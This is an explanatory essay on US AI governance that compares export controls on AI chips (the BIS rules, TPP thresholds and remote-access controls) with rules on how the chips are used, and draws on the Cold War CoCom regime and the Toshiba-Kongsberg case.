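# Hardware controls and rules on use in US AI governance

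## What hardware controls and rules on use each govern

Hardware controls and rules on use are the two main ways the United States has tried to lead in artificial intelligence (AI) while limiting its dangers. A hardware control restricts who may obtain the chips that train and run AI models, or the machines that make those chips. A rule on use restricts what someone who has the technology may do with it. American policy has relied on hardware controls since October 2022, when the government first cut China off from the most advanced AI chips. Officials have since added rules on use, and by late 2026 several measures combined the two. Governments faced the same choice with earlier dual-use technologies (those with both civilian and military uses), such as machine tools, nuclear reactors and satellites.

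### Why AI depends on a few firms' chips

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Engineers train it by repeatedly running data through it, measuring its errors and adjusting the numbers. Running the finished model means using those numbers to compute a response to each new request. Training and running a model both consist mostly of multiplying grids of numbers, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). The graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip originally built for computer graphics, suits this work because it does many multiplications at once.

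Training or running a large AI model takes many GPUs. The European Union's AI Act singles out models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The H200, a data-centre GPU from the American firm NVIDIA, does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its theoretical peak. At that rate, one H200 would take about 320 years to reach the European threshold, and ten thousand would take about twelve days. Running a model takes fewer chips per request, but still many. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, fills about 2,000 gigabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding one copy takes fifteen chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the computing used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months.

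Few companies can supply this hardware. NVIDIA dominates AI chip design, partly because of CUDA, its software for programming the chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues rate CUDA ahead of the equivalents from NVIDIA's American rivals AMD and Intel. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

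That concentration is a large part of why governments try to control computing power, or "compute", which they can measure by the number and speed of chips. Ansari adds that big training runs draw enough electricity for outsiders to detect them and that officials can count the operations. Governments can't control algorithms in the same way, because anyone who has read the paper describing one has the algorithm. Compute denial is the strategy of using hardware controls to keep a rival's computing power low.

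### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls on dual-use goods. Each entry on its control list describes an item in technical terms and names the reason for controlling it, the destinations that require a licence, and any exceptions. Advanced AI chips come under entry 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090. An exporter needs a licence if the product fits an entry, the entry covers the destination, and no exception applies. An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item, or give access to it, abroad or to a foreign person.

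The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and other agencies judge export licence applications by a published policy. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of denial for AI chips bound for Macau or the arms-embargoed countries (Country Group D:5 in the regulations, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea). Under this presumption, officials refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it. When a sale to any other destination needed a licence, the presumption was generally approval.

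A presumption of denial is formally softer than a ban, but it also discourages firms from applying for licenses. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved some chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) estimated that the change would bring 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

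The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a seller needs a licence to sell these items to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, wherever the company itself is located.

The controls described so far depend on what the item is, where it goes and who receives it. An end-use control adds a licence requirement based on what the item will be used for. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created one in November 2026 to cover remote access, which means using chips in a distant data centre over a network without owning or importing them. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a seller to get a licence to ship advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the data centre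 will provide a significant volume of compute to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau. (The document uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, chips. US government documents have used "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" since an executive order of 2026, and the term implies nothing about a system's ability.) Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers, are exempt. Whether a chip needs a licence can therefore depend on what it computes, even if the data centre and the Chinese customer are the same.

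US chip controls would matter little without the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to some goods that never enter the United States, such as a chip shipped from a Taiwanese factory to Shanghai. As the law firm Faegre Drinker explains in *US Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Semiconductor Production* (2024), an item made abroad is subject to US export rules if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a plant that is itself such a product. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added versions of the rule aimed at China's ability to make advanced chips. The analyst Gregory Allen, cited in *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, thought these changes might capture "all of the SME made by any company on Earth" (SME is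 semiconductor manufacturing equipment). The United States still needs the cooperation of allies, above all Japan and the Netherlands, home to the main foreign makers of chip-making machines.

### How the law measures a chip

To put a chip on one side of a line, BIS needs a number. The number is total processing performance (TPP), and Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

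MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 is there because each step consists of one multiplication and one addition. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers in the calculation. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by bit length makes 8-bit and 16-bit performance comparable. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

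The H200 is an example of a chip whose advertised speed must be adjusted before calculating its TPP. NVIDIA advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but a footnote in the datasheet (NVIDIA, 2023) specifies that this is "with sparsity", meaning that the chip skips zeros and at least two of every four values must be zero. The legal measure excludes this shortcut, which halves the figure to 1,979 trillion. NVIDIA already counts multiplications and additions separately, so this figure includes the factor of 2, and the TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The 16-bit figures give the same total.

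The main threshold in entry 3A090 is a TPP of 4,800, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The H200's TPP is more than three times that. The entry also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip, is at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 meets that test if it is no larger than about 270 square millimetres. Because of this density rule, a designer cannot easily avoid the controls by splitting one big processor into several small, dense ones.

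TPP does not measure memory, and for many AI tasks the speed at which data reaches the processor matters as much as the arithmetic. In January 2026, BIS partly accounted for this by requiring a chip for China to have both a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second to qualify for case-by-case review. The H200, with a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, meets both requirements. For data centres that rent out compute, BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips concerned. The end-use control of November 2026 applies when that total exceeds 12,000,000, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and 758 H200s are enough to exceed it.

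### Three meanings of "rule-setting"

People who want the United States to lead by setting rules can mean quite different things, and evidence for one does not support another.

Rules on use may mean conditions written into licences. Since January 2026, an exporter who wants case-by-case review of H200-class chips for China has had to certify, among other things, that the buyer will screen its own customers to keep out unauthorised users. The exporter must also list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. These conditions are rules on use, or close to it. The same policy also includes ordinary hardware controls. Shipments to China may not exceed half the volume sold in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. Licences with conditions often combine the two kinds of rule. The US government enforces the conditions through the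 exporter, which it can punish and refuse the next licence.

Agreements between states on permitted uses work differently, because no licensing office enforces them. Each government promises to refrain from something, or to do it only under certain safeguards, and the others must find out for themselves whether it has complied. Proposals for AI most often borrow from the precedent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Shenzhen agreement, discussed under military uses of AI, is a recent example of such an agreement.

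The remaining meaning involves no prohibition. If foreign companies build on American chips, software and technical standards, they come to depend on American suppliers, and the United States gains influence over how the technology develops. Programmers who have spent years writing for CUDA, for example, have a reason to buy NVIDIA's next chip. The bureau announced the November 2026 controls in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), where it also declared a commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". The controls and this commitment work against each other, because companies cannot adopt technology that they are not allowed to buy.

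A rule-setting strategy, broadly defined, seeks leadership by getting others to adopt one's rules, standards and technology rather than by withholding the technology. It can draw on all three.

### Before possession and after it

Hardware controls and rules on use differ most in when they take effect. When officials refuse a licence, they examine a transaction and a shipment before the buyer has any chips. If the refusal holds, there is no use to monitor. A rule on use starts to matter only at delivery, and it then has to hold for as long as the chips keep running, in a building that the rule's author may never enter.

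Hardware controls are not fully separate from rules on use, because some chips get past the controls. Ansari argues that officials who rely on export controls assume they can check who uses a chip after the sale, and for what. They also assume they can detect diversion, the movement of a controlled item to a buyer or use that its licence does not allow. The controls themselves provide no means of doing either. Once chips get past the controls, a government that tried to deny hardware has the same monitoring problem as one that sold it under conditions.

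Remote access makes hardware controls and rules on use even harder to tell apart, because the customer uses chips that someone else possesses. The end-use control of November 2026 is designed for that situation. It is formally an export control, but like a rule on use, it applies after the chips have been acquired. Suppose a data centre buys chips to serve European customers and a year later rents more than the permitted amount of compute to a Chinese firm. The original sale did not need a licence on account of its intended use, but the change of use does. Morrison Foerster notes that this is so even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original sale.

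### Four questions to put to each case

The first question about any such measure, whether for machine tools in 1949 or AI chips now, is whether anyone can detect a breach. For AI, that depends heavily on the kind of breach. A large data centre is easy to detect because it draws power and gives off heat, but it is much harder to establish what happens inside. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power and network use, but the cloud operators were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work. Meters built into the chips would help, but they would take an estimated eighteen months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

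A buyer refused chips under US hardware controls cannot switch from NVIDIA to AMD, because both are American companies. The buyer needs a supplier beyond the reach of US law, or one in a country that declines to enforce it. Alternative suppliers matter just as much for rules on use, because a buyer who has one can reject the conditions.

Export controls can hurt the country that imposes them, most obviously through lost sales, though the size of those losses is disputed. Makers of chip-making equipment warned that the controls threatened their business. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which ICLE cites, replied that customers outside China replaced the lost demand within a few quarters. Some losses don't appear in sales figures. When BIS asked for comments on its first chip rule, one respondent warned that firms unsure of its meaning would "over-comply" and give up legitimate trade. A reciprocal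 rule on use has a different drawback for the government that proposes it, which must accept the same limit.

How long a control lasts is the hardest of the four to judge in advance. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's data-centre chips doubles every 1.43 years. At that rate, a fixed threshold that BIS set at the speed of the best chip would be about an eleventh of the best chip's speed five years later. The gap between the chips a denied country can buy and the best chips therefore grows without further action, as long as that country cannot make its own. But denial also gives the country a reason to learn how to make them. The researchers note that Britain tried and failed to keep its textile machinery from foreign rivals during the industrial revolution, and they doubt that the gap in AI chips will last long either. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because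 a spinning machine was far easier to copy than a lithography machine that only one company in the world knows how to build.

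## The arguments for denying hardware and for setting rules

Supporters of compute denial argue that chips are the input to AI models that a government can most easily keep from somebody. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument at length. It cites the small number of suppliers and the ease of detecting large data centres, and also stresses that whoever holds a chip can shut other people out by disconnecting it. A chip can also do only so much arithmetic a second, so one user's work displaces another's. Algorithms can't be withheld in this way, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

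Sastry and colleagues don't conclude from this that the United States should cut off China. They argue that governments can use compute to see who is building AI, steer resources and enforce rules, and that denying chips to a rival is only one application. They concede that export controls give the targeted country a reason to build its own chip industry, reduce the revenue of chip firms in democracies, raise tension between states and block harmless research. They write that officials aim the controls at whole countries because governments cannot yet reliably monitor what a chip is doing.

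The inability to see how hardware is used is an argument for denying it, since a rule on use does little if nobody can tell whether it is followed. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on deployment (the running of finished models) to play a part, but give two reasons why they are not enough for the gravest dangers. First, a copy of a trained model runs on few chips, so regulators will struggle to find every copy, and a hostile state or anyone else who steals one will ignore the rules. Second, a small amount of use may cause far greater harm, because someone who designs a pathogen with a single copy of a model can send the design to anyone.

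The seller sees even less inside a rival state. The commentary *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that American companies lose all control over their chips once they sell them. It also quotes Sriram Krishnan, then the senior White House adviser on AI and a leading advocate of exports. Krishnan acknowledged broad concern about China and "what can happen to these GPUs once they are physically inside" when discussing the stricter controls that Washington had introduced in April 2025 on NVIDIA's H20 chip.

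Critics answer that denying hardware has the same weakness. *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that barred buyers can smuggle chips, rent them in the cloud, or steal or download a finished model.

The remaining premise is that more compute means better models and more use of them. Chung, a former US intelligence officer, estimates in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race* that the United States owns roughly ten times as many advanced AI chips as China, and he wants policy to preserve that gap above all. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint because developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and design. But better algorithms also help the country with more chips. It is more useful to ask how far a shortage of compute sets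 a rival back in time, which simple arithmetic can roughly estimate.

### An illustration: how much delay a compute deficit buys

The calculation uses "effective compute", which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. If new algorithms and data let a developer reach the same capability with a tenth of the training compute, each chip provides ten times as much effective compute.

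Suppose the leader's effective compute grows g-fold a year and the rival always has k times less. After t years, the rival has gᵗ/k times what the leader has today. The rival reaches the leader's present level when gᵗ equals k, which gives

t = ln k / ln g

A fivefold deficit is therefore worth about 1.5 years if effective compute triples each year, and 0.7 years if it grows tenfold.

An estimate of threefold growth a year is now too low. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, not counting gains from software. Epoch AI's best guess is that software adds another tenfold gain a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated the software gain at about sixfold a year, with estimates ranging from no gain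 to fiftyfold.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Delay from a fivefold deficit | Delay from a tenfold deficit |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold (compute 5×, software 2×) | 0.7 years | 1.0 year |
| 50-fold (compute 5×, software 10×) | 0.4 years | 0.6 years |
| 250-fold (compute 5×, software 50×) | 0.3 years | 0.4 years |

At Epoch AI's central rates, even a tenfold deficit causes a delay of only about seven months. The delay grows with the logarithm of the deficit, so to double the delay from a fivefold deficit, the leader would have to widen the deficit to twenty-five-fold. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, so training compute probably can't keep growing fivefold a year. If that growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the delay from a fivefold deficit would rise only from five months to six.

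The formula is crude, and some of its omissions understate the rival's deficit while others overstate it. It treats the rival's software as equal to the leader's, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gain it measured (on a logarithmic scale) to changes that depend on the scale of computing. A rival with fewer chips would gain less from those changes, so its real deficit would be larger than k. The 88% figure involves a long extrapolation, since the experiments used at least a hundred thousand times less computing than the training runs the paper applies it to.

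Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps the rival. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute. The formula also holds k fixed, but a country denied chips may fall further behind or start making its own. A country with fewer chips in total may still match the other's largest training run, because a government or company can concentrate the chips it has.

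A short delay can still leave a large gap in capability. A rival with k times less effective compute remains behind by that factor whatever the growth rate, and when progress is fast, models a few months apart can be quite different. The delay also does not measure deployment. A country with a fifth of the chips can run only about a fifth as many copies of the same model, even after it has caught up in training. Denying hardware may well matter more for how much AI a rival can use than for when it gets a given model.

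### Revenue, substitutes and market share

The case for selling chips to China starts with the high cost of designing them. Firms bear much of that cost before the first sale, so those with large markets can spend more on the next generation. In May 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* that the American market alone is too small to support this spending, and that a ban on sales to China takes revenue from American firms and gives their Chinese competitors a captive market. NVIDIA had just reported a $5.5 billion loss from new restrictions on the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with the earlier ones.

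ITIF supports some hardware controls. It backs the allied restrictions on chip-making machines because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." In *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*, from December 2025, it proposed banning all chip sales to organisations that threaten US security, such as those linked to the Chinese military. Other Chinese buyers would wait six or twelve months for each new chip, which would be a mild form of denial. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys rises 49% a year, so a buyer who is a year behind gets about a third less computing for the same money. With effective compute growing fiftyfold a year, that amounts to a delay of about five weeks under the formula.

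Chung replies to ITIF that Beijing will almost certainly build its own chip industry whatever Washington sells. On that view, selling chips does not lead Beijing to hold back, and each chip adds to Chinese capability for as long as it runs. ITIF's figures partly support Chung. They show large Chinese state funds for semiconductors in 2014 and 2019, before the first AI chip controls, though the largest came in 2024. But chipmakers also need customers, and ITIF is still right that a Chinese firm that can buy from NVIDIA has less reason to put up with a weaker domestic chip. The argument about lost revenue is easier to dispute. AI Frontiers reports that American AI companies have been short of chips themselves. If so, NVIDIA can sell at home some of the chips it is barred from selling to China.

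Krishnan has made the broadest case for exports. In an interview reported in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), Krishnan described a race to get most of the world using American chips, models and applications, and said "the metric is market share." One way to measure market share would be to count tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Krishnan left the White House at the end of June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*) and has since continued to argue for giving allies access to American technology, on the podcast *Inside White House AI Policy*.

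Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, objected at the same event that selling chips to China defeats this purpose because the chips help Chinese developers improve their models. Krishnan replied that the sales take revenue from Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, and so slow its progress.

Both could be true, since Amodei was talking about models and Krishnan about chips. Krishnan's case depends on whether customers for American chips also become customers for American models. AI Frontiers argues that one does not follow from the other. Officials who favour exports often have Huawei's success with 5G telephone networks in mind, but a country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment has to use Huawei's software, whereas an NVIDIA chip can run any developer's model. Of 103 models that Chinese developers built in 2024, 100 were trained on American hardware. Dean Ball, the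 main drafter of the 2025 executive order on promoting AI exports, has acknowledged that data centres built abroad with American help could end up running Chinese models.

Market share in chips gives the United States some influence, mostly because it can threaten to withhold the next shipment. That threat is a hardware control, so influence through sales depends on being willing to stop selling. A country that expects to be cut off has reason to look for another supplier. Similarly, CNAS argued in 2023 that broad controls could erode the market dominance that makes controls possible.

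### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Another objection to denying hardware is that it targets the development of AI rather than its adoption. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has argued that countries gain power from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, more by spreading it through their economies than by inventing it first. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) quotes Ding and Allan Dafoe, who found the effects of such technologies on the balance of power to be "broad, delayed, and shaped by indirect productivity spillovers". If AI follows that pattern, a lead of a few months in the best models matters much less than having trained engineers and firms willing to reorganise their work. Critics of export controls conclude that the controls are expensive and strategically irrelevant.

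Supporters of denial reply that AI may not follow the pattern Ding describes. If it brings sudden breakthroughs in weapons or scientific research, even a brief lead could be decisive. Ding's claim is about how quickly economies and armies absorb a technology, so fast progress in AI models does not show which side is right.

Ding's argument is also harder to use against chip controls in particular, because spreading AI through an economy takes chips, and every request to a model uses some. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates from NVIDIA and Amazon that 80 to 90% of the computing work went on running finished models. If adoption matters most, a shortage of chips could hurt a rival more than the delay in training suggests. Small models weaken this point because they run on ordinary devices, and Chatham House expects much of AI's value to come from them.

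### Cooperation with a rival

Some dangers from AI, such as engineered pathogens and self-spreading malware, cross borders. A country can't protect itself from them by restraining only its own developers, so it needs its rivals to accept limits too. A government that is trying to hold a rival back will find it harder to persuade that rival to accept them.

Sastry and colleagues describe one possible form of cooperation, an international AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. Adversaries could join and gradually raise their contributions. The more each country contributed, the less likely it would be to have a hidden project of similar size. They add that nobody has agreed how to govern such a laboratory. Winter-Levy reports a related worry that the United Arab Emirates and India, which had tentatively joined American-backed work on AI safety, might drop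 out if Washington cut off their chips.

Those who favour denial predict the opposite. Winter-Levy summarises their view that each additional country at the frontier gives all of them more reason to cut corners on testing and makes restraint harder to arrange. Denial can also give a rival a reason to negotiate, because the controls can be traded for concessions. In talks with Beijing, the Trump administration put a one-year hold on a rule extending its blacklist of companies to their affiliates, and China suspended its controls on rare earths. Chung, who describes the exchange, thinks it was a bad bargain. It concerned trade, not safety, but it shows that China will negotiate while under export controls.

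### When agreements on dual-use technology hold

Even governments willing to make an agreement need one they can check. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) offers a theory of when such agreements are possible, based on two properties of the technology.

Two properties of a technology affect how hard it is to reach an agreement to control it. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how a country develops and deploys it, and how quickly the owner could convert it from one use to the other. If the two uses look alike, the parties need close inspection to detect cheating. The second property is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors who examine a widely used technology will also learn about other things, including military and trade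 secrets. An agreement is hardest to reach when the parties need intrusive inspections but can't accept them because they would reveal too much.

Vaynman and Volpe applied the theory to 24 weapons technologies. They split some of these by period, which gave 29 episodes.

| Military use easy to tell apart? | In wide use? | Episodes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2 | Agreements on long-range rockets (after 1970) and early space weapons |
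| No | No | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons; none on the other three |
| Yes | Yes | 16 | Agreements verified by intelligence or limited inspections; three imposed on defeated powers |
| No | Yes | 5 | No agreements, except a ban on biological weapons without verification |

Rockets are the most instructive case because the military and civilian versions became easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet missiles and space launchers used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while the space launchers had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. American intelligence could now distinguish them, so the United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on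 limits. Better satellites helped, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that the change in the rockets removed the dual-use problem.

They place AI in the "dead zone", where military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is widely used. An inspector would have to examine an AI system's inner workings to know its purpose, and a government that allowed this could expose many other systems. They therefore expect efforts to limit military AI to fail, and suggest that states agree on rules for behaviour instead. Other countries can see what a weapon does without knowing how it works, though they can respond only after it has done damage.

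This conclusion about AI is a prediction, because the 29 episodes do not include AI and the selection rules excluded components such as microprocessors. Only five episodes fall in the dead zone, and Vaynman and Volpe themselves scored the technologies, already knowing the outcomes. Still, the rocket case is detailed enough to make the mechanism believable. Both sides of the debate over chips can draw on the theory, which supports the claim that nobody can verify peaceful use inside a rival state but also supports a kind of rule on use.

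There may be a way around the dead zone. A limit on the total number of chips would not require anyone to tell military from civilian computing, although it would restrict both. Sastry and colleagues also suggest that chips could keep encrypted logs that a developer could use to prove to inspectors what it had run without revealing the rest. Inspections would then reveal less, if engineers can make the logs work.

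### Control, diffusion and leverage

Besides settling the dispute over China, the United States must decide what to sell to other countries. Winter-Levy, who interviewed officials, companies and analysts in several countries, sorts the positions into three strategies.

Under a strategy of control, only close allies get the most advanced chips and models, which would exclude India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Its best-known advocate, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, expects breakthroughs within a few years that could shift the balance of power. A foreign government with a data centre holding these chips and models on its soil could steal the models or seize the building. The strategy works only while excluded countries cannot buy elsewhere, and Winter-Levy warns that the American position in the chip industry is unlikely to last forever.

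Supporters of diffusion want American technology to reach foreign markets before Chinese firms establish themselves there. Many technology companies take this view, as do analysts who expect AI to change economies gradually. Supporters oppose nearly all controls on software, though some accept limited controls on hardware. Their plan is risky if AI changes economies faster than those analysts expect, because the United States cannot easily take back technology it has sold.

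Leverage means selling chips on the condition that the buyer does something in return. Washington might ask a buyer to protect models against theft, check who rents its data centres, or give up Huawei equipment. Winter-Levy names Lennart Heim and Cullen O'Keefe among those who would use chip exports to spread safety and security rules. Both co-wrote *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which explains why chips are easy to withhold, and they would use that fact to get rules adopted. The 2026 licences for H200-class chips apply a similar idea to China itself.

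Bargaining of this kind requires Washington to know what its chips are worth to the buyer. Otherwise it could give away a strategic technology for minor concessions, or ask for so much that the buyer may turn to China. Bargaining also takes time. Microsoft complained repeatedly about the wait for licences to equip its partnership with the Emirati company G42, even after G42 had reportedly removed its Huawei equipment. According to Emirati sources, Chinese officials cited the delay as proof that the United States was an unreliable partner.

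## Western limits on machine tools and computers, 1949 to 2001

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies tried to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. They coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris. By 1989 its seventeen members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. Some of CoCom's hardest disputes were over machine tools and computers. American controls on fast computers continued after CoCom ended and are the closest precedent for today's limits on AI chips.

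### A committee with a veto and no treaty

*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) calls CoCom a "gentlemen's agreement". No treaty bound the members, and they kept the proceedings secret, partly to avoid political trouble at home. They maintained separate lists of restricted nuclear items, munitions and dual-use goods, and the dual-use list caused most of the arguments.

A firm that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc applied to its own government. The government could decide alone on the less sensitive items, which made up about half of the dual-use list. For the rest, it had to ask CoCom for an exception, and every member had to agree. Members had eighteen days to decide, plus two more weeks if they were deadlocked. Changes to the lists also needed unanimity, so any member could veto an exception or a list change.

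The veto had limited force because each government chose whether to bring a sale to the committee. In 1976 an American toolmaker, Cyril Bath, applied to ship ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then relented when it learned that the Soviets could get such presses from France. French firms had already sold them without asking CoCom. The committee then turned down the American request on the ground that France had never admitted to its sales, so Cyril Bath lost the business even though it had followed the procedure.

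CoCom left enforcement to national customs and licensing officials. Wrubel reports that in 1987 the US export licensing office had 488 officials and its Norwegian counterpart had six. CoCom itself had about a dozen permanent staff and a budget of roughly $500,000. The paperwork included a certificate from the importing country's government that the goods had arrived and would not leave again without permission. Officials could also ask the buyer to declare what the goods were for.

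According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members kept to a narrow list of military goods. During the détente of the 1970s, members asked for thousands of exceptions a year. One exception allowed Bryant Grinder, an American company, to sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped them improve the guidance of their ballistic missiles. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions for the Soviet Union, according to the National Academies.

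Washington also acted outside CoCom. It was the only member to claim control over goods after they had left its territory, and in 1982 it tried to stop British, French and West German firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. The European governments told their firms to honour the contracts, and the United States backed down. In *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*, the historians John Krige and Mario Daniels call this dispute CoCom's low point.

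The members dissolved CoCom in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 participating states, including Russia, and names no target country. The states share a control list and exchange information about exports, but each decides for itself what to sell, and none can veto another's exports.

### The milling machines in Leningrad

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules began when John Walker, who sold US Navy secrets to the Soviet Union, revealed that the Americans were tracking Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. Quieter propellers need smoother, more precisely shaped blades, so Soviet buyers looked for machines that could cut them.

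In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. Under contracts signed in 1981, Toshiba Machine sold four milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high and could move its cutting tools along nine axes at once and shape propellers thirty feet across. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them and the software for designing propellers. Toshiba Machine later sold four more machines, with five axes each, for $10.7 million.

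CoCom's rules banned the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how two sellers misdeclared their exports. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that the first four machines were a two-axis model for an electricity utility in Leningrad. The other four, which had five axes, left Japan declared as drilling equipment. Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its computers were for simpler machines. All eight machines went to Leningrad, where the first four were installed in a shipyard.

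The companies shipped the goods directly, although smugglers usually routed theirs through a third country. Japanese officials accepted the description on the permit, and nobody compared it with what was in the crates. A two-storey machine is very easy to inspect, so a single visit to the factory might have stopped the sale.

Accounts of how the sale was discovered conflict, but none attributes the discovery to a routine check. In the Japanese version, Wako Koeki's Moscow manager demanded money for his silence, did not get it, and wrote to CoCom in December 1985. Pentagon officials told reporters that they had pieced the story together from a series of clues. According to Harvard Kennedy School, the CIA learned of the sale in 1986. The public learned of it from a Detroit newspaper in April 1987.

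Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost the company an estimated $100 million or more. The chairman and president of the parent company resigned. In March 1988 a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives, but only for supplying parts and software after the sale. The three-year limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had expired, the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager.

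Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the lawn of the Capitol, and several introduced bills to ban all Toshiba products from the country. Large American firms lobbied against the bills because they depended on Toshiba parts. Galeev and Sastry write in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that Washington fully banned Toshiba imports, but the sanctions order that CustomsMobile reproduces was narrower. It banned imports from the two offending subsidiaries for three years, while their parent companies lost only their federal contracts. The order also had exceptions.

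Estimates of the damage vary so widely that they are hard to use. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported that the Pentagon first put the cost of undoing it at $1 billion or more. A Pentagon official later estimated $25 to $30 billion over fifteen to twenty years, and said Soviet propeller designers had gained seven to ten years. King's College London found allegations of up to $100 billion. Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* traces the $30 billion figure mainly to what it calls a hyperbolic claim that the United States would have to replace its entire fleet of nuclear submarines.

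There are other reasons to doubt the larger figures. French firms had already sold the Soviet Union similar machines, and Toshiba Machine, which had refused earlier Soviet requests, agreed to sell after learning this. American officials first blamed the nine-axis machines for the quieter submarines, then concluded that the five-axis machines had cut the submarine propellers and that the larger nine-axis ones were used for aircraft carriers. Soviet engineers had also made progress of their own. The sale very likely helped the Soviet navy, but nobody has shown how many years it saved.

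### The Bucy report and the control of know-how

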